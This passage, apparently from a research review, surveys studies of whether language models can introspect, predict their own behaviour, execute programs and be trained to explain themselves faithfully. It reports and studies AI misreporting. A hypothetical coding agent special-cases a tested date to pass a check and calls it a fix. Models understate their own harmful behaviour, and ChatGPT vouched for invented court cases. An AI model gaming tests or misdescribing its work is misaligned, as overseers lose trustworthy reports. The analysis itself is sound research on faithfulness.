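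A model might predict its own behaviour by memorising facts about itself. To test this, the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, but did not train it to predict the new behaviour. Its predictions still shifted towards the new behaviour, which memorised facts about the old behaviour can't explain.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, working out internally what it would write and basing its answer on that. When asked about a long response, models often did no better than always guessing the most common behaviour, perhaps because they can't simulate a long response before writing it. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a user's follow-up question would sway them. These limits matter for models' explanations of their plans, which usually cover many steps and can leave out such influences.

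### Near-twins as outsiders

GPT-4o may predict Llama badly just because the two models are so different. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that every model resembles itself more than any other model, so even without introspecting, it could predict itself better than an outsider could. A fairer test would use an outsider very similar to the model. Song and colleagues tested 21 open models with 1.5B to 405B parameters, including versions of the same model trained from different random starting points.

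Their first experiment used pairs of sentences, S₁ and S₂, of which only one was grammatical. They measured each model's preference directly from the probabilities it gave the sentences:

direct preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

They also asked the model which sentence was better, or whether each one was acceptable, and measured how strongly it favoured each answer. If a model introspects, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences better than those of a nearly identical model. The match was no better, and even within a single model, the correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, gave the same result, even for strings of random words with no right answer.

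However, a model can answer "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" from what it has learned about grammar, without consulting its own probabilities. The experiments found no sign that these models used privileged access, but the models may not have needed it to answer.

Tests of whether models can judge their own performance have also found little evidence of special self-knowledge. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to predict whether each model's answers to exam questions were right. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. Qwen may have been better at spotting wrong answers, so the researchers repeated the test without showing the answers, and still found little sign that models had an advantage in predicting their own correctness.

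### Asking models what they would do

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, studied behaviour that developers care about, such as lying under pressure. For each of nine evaluations, they measured how often a model behaved in a certain way under different conditions. In one evaluation, they measured how often it abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back, for each exam subject. They then correlated these rates with several kinds of prediction. The table shows the average correlations across 12 model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5.

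| Evidence for the prediction | Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, about themselves | 0.35 |
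| Other models' measured behaviour | The average of their rates | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself was therefore no better than asking it about AI agents in general. The 0.35 for other models is harder to interpret because it averages several models' answers, which removes some noise. The larger commercial models were no more accurate about themselves than the smaller ones. The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was that models reported rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower than they did for AI agents in general.

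The result means more on evaluations where models behave differently, because on some they behave so similarly that there is almost nothing to know about one model in particular. On two evaluations of agents that had to follow a policy, most of the variation was specific to each model. Models' predictions about themselves correlated with their behavior at 0.11 and 0.22, compared with −0.09 and 0.02 for their predictions about agents in general. But other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior about as well or better, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.21. The models also saw only the start of each agentic task, so they may have predicted poorly because long interactions are hard to forecast.

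These results don't contradict those of Binder and colleagues, who trained their models to predict themselves and had most success with short outputs. Mayne and colleagues, however, found a small advantage for models' own explanations without such training. In reasoning models, this advantage might come from the hidden reasoning they wrote before answering, but Gemma 3, which writes none, had an advantage too. The outside explainers came from other model families, though, so the advantage could still come from a model's greater similarity to itself than to those explainers.

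### Planting a concept in the activations

Prediction tests have to rule out everything an outsider could infer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* avoids this problem by changing the model's activations while keeping the prompt the same. To get a direction for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words. Adding this direction to the activations at one layer injects the concept. In the prompt, Lindsey tells the model that researchers may inject "thoughts" and asks whether it detects one and what it is about.

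A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, reported a thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with nothing injected, none of the released Claude models reported a thought, although some unreleased variants trained to avoid refusals often did. Injection didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so it wasn't just making the model more agreeable.

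The model failed most trials. After one injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When the prompt asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, its responses suggested introspection in just 2 of 50 trials.

The scoring follows Lindsey's four conditions for introspection. The researcher chose the concept, so they can check whether the report is accurate. The trials with no injection show that the report depends on the planted state. The model must notice the thought before mentioning the concept, which rules out inference from its own text. The evidence is indirect for the fourth condition, that the model registers the state before putting it into words. A direction for "ocean" should make the model write "ocean", but there is no obvious reason it should make the model write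 "yes", which suggests some step in between.

Another experiment is more relevant to plans. The researcher put the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, and in the next turn the model called it an accident. But if the researcher had also inserted "bread" into the model's activations before that point, the model accepted the word as intentional. So its answer about its intention depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text. The model was also wrong to call the word intentional, since the researcher had supplied both the word and the apparent intention.

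### Noticing a thought without identifying it

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. With garbled answers excluded, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections at its best layer and Llama detected 31.7%, with no false alarms in 80 control runs. But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer.

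Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". If it had partly read the planted concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to that concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is, much as the people Nisbett and Wilson studied made up plausible reasons.

Some of Qwen's reports of injected thoughts may reflect a bias towards answering "yes". At one of the better settings, it also answered "yes" 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than this at the same setting, so the bias doesn't explain all of its reports.

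*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) found that Gemma 3 27B uses largely separate mechanisms to notice an injected concept and to name it. When the model is asked whether it notices an injected thought, certain features push it to answer "no" by default. An injected concept activates features in earlier layers that suppress these default features, so the model can answer "yes". Before the training that turned it into an assistant, the model reported an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Tests on another model traced the improvement in telling these cases apart to preference training.

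This later training also seems to hide part of the ability. Removing the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests raised its detection rate for injections from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%, so the usual success rates may underestimate what models can detect.

A model that explains an earlier choice has to draw on an earlier state, but in most of these experiments the injection was still active while the model answered. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed a first exchange whose text was fixed, and stopped before asking the model about the injection. The injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. The signal for "yes"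 was much stronger in the layers just before the last few than in the final output.

The effect is fragile, because the same document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Qwen did about as well when the prompt wrongly claimed that the researchers had retrained it, so it probably couldn't tell what they had done. It could often pick the planted concept from a list of nine, and under the best prompt it almost always recognised "programming" but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that planting a concept makes the model more likely to produce its name anyway, so a correct choice need not come from introspection.

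### Is detecting an anomaly introspection?

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) first examines studies in which models learned from examples to predict labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input predicted the labels as well as the models did, or better, so the models didn't need privileged access to their activations. Injection experiments, which change the activations directly, avoid this problem because the input stays the same.

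They argue that a model could succeed in the usual design just by detecting that something is odd, since this is true of every trial with an injection. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which could detect injections in the usual design, often classified these trials as injections too. When the researchers offered "manipulation through the text" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably distinguish it from injection.

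Singh and colleagues also want evidence that the model represents facts about its own states. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number crosses a threshold could be very accurate, but it wouldn't be monitoring itself in that sense. They conclude only that these experiments fail to show introspection, not that models are incapable of it.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* responds with a harder task. The prompt contains ten labelled tokens, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model must give the label of the affected token or answer "none". Averaged over six sets of labels, Qwen3-4B found the right token in 54% of injected trials, Llama 3.1 8B in 44% and Gemma 3 12B in 66%. Guessing among the tokens would give 10%. Injecting random directions of the same size didn't work. The researchers had selected concepts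 that the models located well, so the rates would be lower for typical concepts.

A signal that showed only that something had changed would not let the model locate the change. The researchers also found one small group of attention heads that influences whether the model reports a change and another that influences which token it names. They argue that detecting an anomaly is a form of introspection if the report depends on the internal change through an internal route and doesn't simply translate that change into an answer.

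This is privileged access compared with an outsider who sees only the text, because the text was identical wherever the injection was. But the models detected a disturbance that researchers had planted. None of the injection experiments shows a model reading an ordinary state, such as a plan it formed itself, and the models' poor results at naming concepts suggest that they could easily invent an account of such a plan.

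### The argument that models cannot explain themselves

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that what models write about their own outputs isn't explanation. When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the software runs the model again to produce more text. A true explanation must draw on the training data, parameters or activations behind the original answer, and if the model has no access to these, its text can't reflect them. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are meant to describe. In one example, ChatGPT assured a lawyer that the court cases it had invented were real.

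The argument assumes that the model has no access to what produced its answer, which is too strong. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues changed the model's activations for earlier text without changing the text itself, and this changed the model's later answer. Reports can also draw on what training stored in the parameters. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to use randomly chosen weights in their decisions, and the models could partly report those weights. The argument works better for an agent whose software has replaced the earlier text with a summary.

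"Exoplanation" often fits what models do, as it does for Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1. Sarkar is also right that such text can be useful. Someone who gets a spreadsheet formula from a model mostly needs to know what the formula does, and they can check the model's explanation against the formula.

Sarkar recommends that a model asked to explain itself reply that it is "incapable of explaining my own behaviour", then offer arguments for and against its answer. Offering the arguments is sensible, but training models to give the disclaimer might suppress true reports along with false ones. Models correctly detected many more injections after Macar and colleagues trained them to affirm, rather than deny, that they have thoughts and internal states.

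## How could a model learn to go from a described problem to a program's output?

A model that can't explain its own computation may still be able to predict what its plans will do. Programs are good plans for testing this because a computer follows them exactly and produces a definite result. This avoids the disagreements people had about whether household agents had kept to their plans.

### Writing, executing and answering directly

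Suppose the task is to find the second-largest distinct number in the list [5, 1, 5, 3], which is 3. In Python, `sorted(set(numbers))[-2]` removes the duplicates, sorts what is left and takes the second number from the end. The program `sorted(numbers)[-2]` incorrectly keeps the duplicates, so it sorts the list into 1, 3, 5, 5 and returns 5.

Let d be the description of a task, p a program, x an input and y an output. A model can learn three mappings:

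- *Writing*, d → p: the model reads the description and writes a program.
- *Executing*, (p, x) → y: the model reads a program and an input and predicts the output.
- *Answering directly*, (d, x) → y: the model reads the description and the input and gives the output, with no program in between.

Writing a program, executing one, and answering directly from a description each need different training data. To teach writing, developers use problem descriptions with solutions, or let the model write programs and reward those that pass tests. To teach execution, they can generate as many examples as they like, because a computer supplies the right output for any program that runs. To teach direct answering, they need descriptions with inputs and correct outputs. They can get the outputs by running a correct program on the inputs, then leave the program out of the training example.

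A model that can write programs and execute them could answer a described problem directly by doing one after the other. But a correct direct answer doesn't show that the model has a program it could report. In Ryd's table-lookup task, models learned to give the right colour but couldn't state the subtraction the task required.

### Learning to execute

In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained a small recurrent network to predict the output of short Python programs. The network, an older design, read each program one character at a time and carried a memory forward. One program starts with 8,584, adds 920 eight times, then adds 1,500 and 7,567, and the network had to write 25011. It started training with no information about what the characters meant, so it also had to learn that "+" means addition and that 7 follows 6.

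The order of training mattered a lot. Moving gradually from simple programs to harder ones sometimes worked worse than using hard programs throughout, but mixing programs of random difficulty into the gradual progression worked better than either. With this mixture, the network added two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy. The reported accuracies overstate how well the network would do on its own, though, because the researchers gave it the correct earlier digits when it predicted each new one.

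In *Code Execution with Pre-trained Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained a model named CodeExecutor on execution traces, because a program's output alone reveals little about how the program reached it. A trace records each line the computer runs and the values of the variables at that point. In one of their examples, a loop repeatedly subtracts 7 from n, and the trace shows n going from 10 to 3 to −4 before the program prints 2. The training data contained about 15 million examples, from single lines of code to altered competition programs.

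On programs for competition problems it hadn't seen, CodeExecutor gave the right output 48.1% of the time, compared with 17.5% for Codex, an OpenAI model given three examples in its prompt. CodeExecutor got the whole trace right only 33.4% of the time, so it seems to have sometimes written wrong steps and still given the right output.

By then, models were fairly good at writing short programs. Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google reported in 2021 that models could write programs whose outputs they couldn't predict. According to Liu, Lu and colleagues' summary of that work, even the largest models, with up to 137 billion parameters, generally failed to predict outputs, whether they saw a few examples or were trained further.

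Meta's *CWM* (2025) shows how much of this gap training can close. CWM (Code World Model) has 32 billion parameters, and its training data included execution traces of more than 120 million Python functions. To measure what the traces contributed, the team trained 8-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of data. Adding traces raised accuracy on CruxEval, a benchmark that asks for the outputs of short functions, from 44.6% to 73.9%. But it barely changed the share of software issues the models fixed in SWE-bench Verified (18.6% without traces and 18.4% with them). Adding records of code changes from GitHub raised the share of issues fixed from 14.6% to 18.6%, while accuracy on output prediction fell slightly, from 45.4% to 44.6%. Writing code and predicting its output therefore seem to be largely separate skills, at least in models of this size.

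The finished CWM predicted 94.3% of CruxEval outputs correctly when it could reason in writing first, 87.7% when it wrote out a trace, and 66.6% when it had to answer immediately. On a test of predicting whether programs ever stop running, it scored 94% with written reasoning and 37% without it, which is below the 50% it would get by always answering "yes". So Austin's finding no longer holds for short functions, provided the model can write out the steps. These are 2025 scores for a mid-sized model, and stronger models have appeared since.

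Judging whether a program is correct is harder than predicting one output, because the program has to work for every input. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) notes that models are still unreliable judges of code, including their own, without outside feedback such as test results.

CWM can also predict a trace for a function that nobody has written. Given only a description or some required outputs, it predicts the steps of a run and then assembles the function from the lines in the trace. *CWM* contains only a few early examples of this, but in them the model goes almost directly from description to output and produces the program as a by-product.

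### Learning a program from its text

Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, tested whether a model could learn what a program does without seeing any of its outputs. They used two losses, which training makes as small as possible:

writing loss = −log P(p | d)

output loss = −log P(y | d, x)

The writing loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the program after reading its name or description. The output loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the right output after reading the name or description and an input. In the more successful version, the researchers first trained a model with both losses on 100 programs. They then trained it with only the writing loss on 100 others, so it saw their code but not their outputs. Finally, they asked it for the second set's outputs without showing it the code.

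The programs did random arithmetic and had invented names, such as "Zibble", so the model couldn't guess what they did. Qwen3-14B gave no correct outputs before training and was correct 37% of the time after both stages, while either stage alone achieved little. The model learned to execute programs from reading their code only after it had learned from other programs how code relates to outputs.

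After the first stage, the text of one program could teach the model as much as 100 examples of that program's behaviour. Larger models sometimes gave the right output without writing any steps, though they were right less often than when they could write them. Training on source code worked better than training on an equivalent description in English, but it was less reliable than putting the code in the prompt.

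Another set of programs used real problem statements from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, as descriptions. This comes closest to going from a described problem to an output. The models already did well on these problems, and the two-stage training gave the highest accuracy.

This reverses the experiment in which GPT-3.5 learned functions from their inputs and outputs and then wrote definitions of them. It also gives a model an unusually good basis for describing its method. Qwen3-14B never saw an output from the second set of arithmetic programs, so when it reliably gets their outputs right, it must be using the code. If it recited that code as its method, it would correctly name the source of its answer, even if it hadn't followed the steps as written.

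### Looking for a program's states in the activations

If a model works through a program internally, its activations should contain the program's intermediate states, such as the list after sorting. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, looked for such states in a model with 350 million parameters. They trained it from scratch on 500,000 programs for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid. Each training text gave five pairs of starting and finishing grids, then a program that turned each starting grid into its finishing grid. The programs had six to ten instructions, such as "move" and "turnRight", and the text never showed the grids between instructions. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new tasks.

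As the model wrote a program, probes used its activations to predict which way the robot would be facing at that point, how far it would be from its starting position and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The simplest probe reached an average accuracy of 63% and the most complex one 82%. Over the second half of training, the probes' accuracy rose in step with the model's ability to write correct programs.

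The activations might contain only a list of the instructions so far, and the probe might compute the robot's states from that list. To control for this, Jin and Rinard changed what the instructions meant, recalculated the robot's states and trained new probes on the same activations. If the activations held only a list, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones. But the new probes were less accurate, by 1.4 to 5.9 percentage points when left and right turns swapped meanings and by 2.3 to 13.4 points when all five instructions changed.

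This is good evidence that the activations contain more than a list, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret. Two of the five original instructions neither turn nor move the robot, while all five replacements do one or the other, so the larger drop may come partly from a harder prediction task. Swapping left and right avoids this problem, and in that test the most complex probe lost less than two points. However, a small drop would also be expected if the activations do hold the real states, because a mirrored path is easy to work out from the real one.

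Jin and Rinard also trained probes to predict states that the robot would reach through instructions the model hadn't yet written. They suggest that the results show what the model intends to write. Two instructions ahead, the best probe scored 77.3%, compared with 75.6% for assuming that the robot's state won't change. One instruction ahead, it scored 79.2%, below the 83.9% for the same assumption. The probe is at a small disadvantage in this comparison because it has to infer the current state, but the results are still only slight evidence of a plan. The model worked from grids instead of prose, and its programs had no loops or conditions, so we can't conclude much from the study about how a large model handles a problem described in English.

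### Do models use what the probes find?

Agents working on real software carry similar information in their activations. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, collected 22,714 runs from two open models and trained probes to detect whether the current code would pass all its tests. The best probe had an AUC of 0.83, meaning it ranked a random passing case above a random failing one 83% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Other probes predicted how the code would do later in the run better than chance, up to about 25 steps ahead.

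A probe could do well by recognising easy tasks, where both present and future code is more likely to pass, so its success doesn't establish that the agents foresee what their plans will achieve. Campos and colleagues found that their predictors of whether a program is correct still worked on a new benchmark largely because they identified problems on which the model tends to fail. The predictors had limited ability to rank different programs for the same problem. The agents' runs also contained a median of only two edits, so the code may sometimes have been unchanged 25 steps later. A probe would have to distinguish the program that leaves out "distinct" from the one that includes it to show that the agents grasp a particular plan.

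Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, came closer to such a test. They trained probes to recognise a variable's role, such as holding the largest value found so far, then tested them on pairs of programs: an original and an edited version in which the variable no longer had that role. The probes scored the original higher in 81% to 88% of pairs, but at their normal threshold they still classified about 70% of the edited variables as having the role.

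The researchers also steered models along directions for these roles while the models wrote programs. In one selected case, this turned a function that always returned 0 into a working search for the most frequent item. Overall, steering often gave a variable the intended role but broke the program. Changes that left the program working weren't clearly more common than with random directions. So the models represent these roles, but there is little sign that the directions control them usefully. Even a successful intervention can mislead, because replacing part of an activation may act through pathways that are normally dormant, as *Latent Assembly* (2026) notes.

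Campos and colleagues asked Qwen3-Coder-30B whether programs were correct and tried to find the part of its activations that decides the answer. They looked for a small set of directions where copying the activations from one run into another also transferred the "Yes" or "No". They then trained a probe on those directions to predict whether the model's verdict was right. When the programs were in a different programming language from the training examples, this probe beat the best ordinary method by 0.04 AUC on average. It had no consistent advantage with gpt-oss-20b or on a different benchmark, so the approach is promising but far from dependable.

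### Explanations that someone else can execute

Researchers can also treat a model's explanation as a program. In *TRUE*, Yang (2026) had models explain their answers as a list of operations, without stating intermediate values or the final answer. A second model, with tools such as a calculator, followed the steps without seeing the original question. The explanation passed if the second model reached the correct answer.

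When GPT-4o-mini had answered a question correctly, its explanation passed 98.1% of the time on school mathematics and 94.9% on CruxEval, averaged over four prompting methods. Its explanations passed only 38.5% of the time on questions that combine facts from several sources, because steps alone can't supply missing facts.

Passing this test shows that the steps are enough to reach the answer, not that the model took them. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have carried the 1 would pass, for example. Cases where the steps lead to a different answer from the model's are more informative. When GPT-4.1-nano got questions wrong on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, its explanations still led the second model to the right answer 24.6% of the time. Either GPT-4.1-nano made a mistake while following its own steps, or it reached its answer another way. A test of faithfulness should therefore compare the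 result of the steps with the model's own answer, whether or not that answer is right.

### One task, three results

Suppose a model answers a question about the list [5, 1, 5, 3] directly, writes a program for the same task and describes the method it used for both. We can then compare its direct answer with the program's output and with the result a person gets by following the description. If the model writes "I remove duplicates, sort the numbers and take the second from the end", the person gets 3. If it leaves out the step of removing duplicates, the person gets 5.

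| Direct answer | Program returns | Account implies | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | All are right, but separate methods could agree because any sound method gives 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | The model probably misread the task, and its account reflects this |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | The model understood the task, but its account misdescribes its program |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | The account fits the program, but the direct answer came about differently |
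| 5 | 3 | 3 | The model can write and describe a method that it failed to apply when answering |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | The account fits the direct answer but not the program |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | The account describes a correct method that neither result reflects |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | The account leaves out a step that both results seem to need |

The third row is the most likely to mislead a user, because the direct answer is right and the explanation is sensible, but the program has a bug. Showing the model its program and asking what it will return helps here. If the model predicts 5, it can execute the program and could detect the bug, whereas if it predicts 3, it is probably basing its prediction on the intended program instead of the code it wrote.

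The choice of list also matters, because the two programs return different outputs only when the largest number appears more than once. For [5, 1, 4, 3], both return 4, so a model that wrongly claimed to remove duplicates would pass. The model might also have guessed the answer for a single list, so researchers would need many lists with a repeated maximum, and several answers for each, to establish its method.

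### What a grasp of the program would add

A model that can reliably execute its own programs can predict what they will do before anyone runs them. Similarly, an agent can predict the result of a command or an edit. CWM also trained on 3 million recorded agent runs, learning to predict both the agent's actions and the computer's responses. Adding these runs raised the share of SWE-bench issues that the 8B model fixed from 18.4% to 22.1%. A model that makes such predictions could include a plan's expected consequences when it describes the plan, and a user could check them.

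A model could predict a program's output accurately and still describe its own computation incorrectly. When CWM gives an output without writing any steps, it computes the output in its activations by a method that nobody has described. If it then writes a line-by-line trace, the trace may match exactly what Python would do but not how CWM got the output. The trace could describe both only if CWM's activations represented the program's successive states and its output depended on those representations. Jin and Rinard found signs of such representations in one small model, but they didn't test whether what the model wrote depended on them.

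Forecasts can still expose a false account of a goal. Suppose the agent with the leap-year bug adds an exception for 29 February 2028 and describes this as a repair. It can correctly forecast that the test will pass, whether its goal was to fix the bug or only to pass the test. But if the user asks what the function will do with 29 February 2032, the agent can answer accurately only by saying that the function will reject the date, which shows the user that the bug remains.

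## How can a model be trained to explain itself faithfully?

Standard training never checks a model's explanation of itself against what the model does, but researchers can add such a check. When the explanation and the behavior disagree, training can change either one. Suppose the coding agent writes that it will repair the leap-year bug, but instead adds an exception for the tested date. Developers could train it to write that it is trying to get the test to pass, so that its explanation reflects its computation. Or they could train it to repair the bug whenever it writes that it will, so that its computation depends on its explanation. Both would make the explanation true, but the first leaves the user with the same bad fix.

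### Making behaviour depend on the account

*Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz, DeepMind, 2022) describes an early attempt to make an agent's behaviour depend on its explanation. The agent, which wasn't a language model, operated in a simulated house where each of four rooms held a duck with an invented tag, such as "dax" or "plork". It earned a reward for touching the duck with the requested tag. The tags usually stayed in place from one trial to the next, so remembering them helped the agent do better. A small added network, called a decoder, turned the agent's memory into a report of which room each tag was in.

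Such a report can be accurate without affecting anything the agent does. Roy and colleagues therefore fed the reports back to the agent as input, but this had hardly any effect because the agent's memory already held the same information. So at random moments in training, they reset the agent's memory to its state at the start of the episode but still passed on the latest report. The agent could then find the right duck only by using the report.

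To test the result, Roy and colleagues planted a report that the requested duck was in a randomly chosen room and checked whether the agent went there next. Agents trained with resets went there far more often than agents that had only received the reports. The effect was weaker when the reports were sentences instead of simple codes. Because the researchers had to reset the agent's memory whenever they planted a report, the test shows that the agent can act on a report, but not how much it relies on one when its memory is intact. The reports covered only beliefs about the ducks, and the researchers left goals and plans to future work.

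Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, work with language models and train in both directions. In their example, Llama 3.1 8B states a rule that it won't respond to requests that invoke discrimination, but when a user asks for an argument that people should ignore non-Western thinkers, it writes one. The researchers ask for the rule and the response in separate conversations, so the model can't see one while writing the other. If e is the stated rule, b is the response and φ is a score for how well the rule predicts the response, then training minimises:

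loss = −average of φ(e, b)

If the researchers train only the rules the model states, it learns to state a laxer rule that fits what it does, whereas if they train only its responses, it learns to refuse. Training the rules raised another model's accuracy at predicting refusals from 36% to 92%. Training the responses cut the failure rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5%, without making the model much more likely to refuse harmless requests.

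Unlike the agent with the ducks, this model doesn't read its rule before it responds. Training has already made the rule and response match, so editing the rule's text wouldn't change the response. The score φ is also subjective here, because a panel of language models decides whether a response complies with a rule.

Pres and colleagues ran a second experiment without a jury. They taught a model to produce sequences of heads and tails for 100 named coins, each with its own bias, and told it the true bias of 50 of them. For another 40, they rewarded it only for stating biases that fitted its own sequences. They did neither for the last 10. On those 10, the fit between the stated biases and the model's own sequences rose from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect fit. A model that had been given the true biases of all 90 other coins reached 0.62. At least when the report is a single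 number, rewarding a model for reports that match its own behaviour can work as well as supplying the right answers, once the model has seen some examples of correct reports.

### Using experiments as an answer key

For most accounts, nobody knows the right answer in advance. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, get it from experiments on the model. They train an explainer to answer three kinds of question about a target model:

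- *What does a feature represent?* The explainer receives a direction from the target's activations in place of a word, and has to describe the text that activates it, such as "city names". An automated procedure supplies the reference description.
- *What would happen if an activation changed?* The target continues "Paris is the capital of", but with some activations copied from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the continuation changes, and to what. Activation patching supplies the answer.
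- *What would happen without part of the input?* The target answers an exam question that includes a hint. The explainer has to predict whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what. The researchers delete the hint and run the target again to find out.

If q is a question and E is the answer from the experiment, the loss is:

loss = −average of log P(E | q)

The loss is low when the explainer gives a high probability to what the experiment found, so sounding right does not by itself lower the loss. The target model stays fixed during training, so when a model "explains itself" in this study, a retrained copy is describing the original.

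The table gives two scores, both out of 100, for how well different explainers described features and activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The first is a judge model's rating of how closely descriptions of new features matched the references. The second measures how well descriptions of whole activations, which the explainers hadn't trained on, predicted where similar activations occur in text.

| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
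|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The nearest-neighbour method finds the most similar feature in the training data and copies its description, so it shows how well memorising alone would do. Llama 3.1 8B clearly did better. With only 0.8% of the training features, it scored about 54 on new features, which is 71% of its final score and close to what the nearest-neighbour method scored with all of them.

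Li and colleagues take these results as evidence of privileged access, but Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the target, described the target's features about as well as the target did. Explainers seem to do better when their activations are more similar to the target's. Llama 3.1 70B fits this pattern, since its score on new features rose from 63.9 to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a mapping between its activations and the target's. Every explainer also receives the feature it has to describe, so the target has no private information in this test and is only better at reading activations in its own format.

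The target model had a larger advantage on questions about the effects of changes. Qwen3 8B predicted the effects of patching its own activations exactly right 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same task. For the effects of removing hints, Qwen was right 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%. Without training, Qwen was right only 5.0% of the time on patching and 8.9% on hints. But Llama is from a different model family, and a model more similar to Qwen might have closed this gap too.

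### When training changes the model being explained

Training a model to explain its behaviour can also change that behaviour. Suppose a model answers A when an exam question includes a hint and B when it doesn't. Researchers train it to write that removing the hint would change its answer to B. If this training also makes the model answer B when it sees the hint, the explanation is no longer true, because removing the hint no longer changes the answer.

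Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, limit such changes by adding a second term to the loss. Here e is the explanation that was true of the original model, and q is the question about it:

loss = average of −log P(e | q) + λ × average of KL(original ‖ current)

The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) penalises the model for answering ordinary questions differently from the original, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

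The penalty reduced the drift but didn't stop it, so in some cases the correct explanation for the trained model differed from the correct one for the original. In these cases, the trained model usually gave the explanation that was true of its current behaviour rather than the one it had learned. It did so 79% of the time for hints in exam questions, 82% for judgements of people's conduct in stories from Reddit, and 63% for refusals that might depend on the user's stated role. Guo and colleagues call this *introspective coupling*. When they removed the penalty, the explanations fitted the original model better than the trained one.

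To check whether the new behaviour was simply easier to explain, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on the trained model's explanations. The copy explained the trained model less well than the trained model explained itself.

The model's explanations changed along with its behaviour rather than continuing to match the training labels, which suggests that it had not only stored facts about itself. It could also explain behaviour it had learned without any explanations. Guo and colleagues trained it to answer nonsense questions, such as one about the "microphase label" of a "sorvian crystal", but to explain only its answers to real questions. It then correctly explained the effect of hints for 90.5% of the nonsense questions it had trained on.

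Activation patching suggests that the explanation draws on much of the computation that produces the answer given with the hint. The researchers took pairs of questions with the same hint, where the hint changed the answer to one question but not to the other. They patched one layer and token at a time and recorded the effects on the answer and on the explanation. Across these positions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, 0.527 in the model trained without it, and about 0.20 in the original model. The explanation must also state what the answer would be without the hint, and for that answer the effects were correlated only when the researchers patched in one direction.

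Guo and colleagues propose that coupling appears when enough of the training explanations are true of the model at the time. They tested this by rewriting the explanations throughout training so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour. Coupling appeared when the share was at least 70%. When it was 60% or less, the explanations came to describe both the current model and the original model poorly.

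They also report evidence against their hypothesis. Raising the learning rate, which makes each training update larger, moved the model's behaviour further from the labels. This should have weakened coupling, but coupling became stronger. Training only a small adapter changed behaviour less than training the whole model, yet small adapters produced no coupling.

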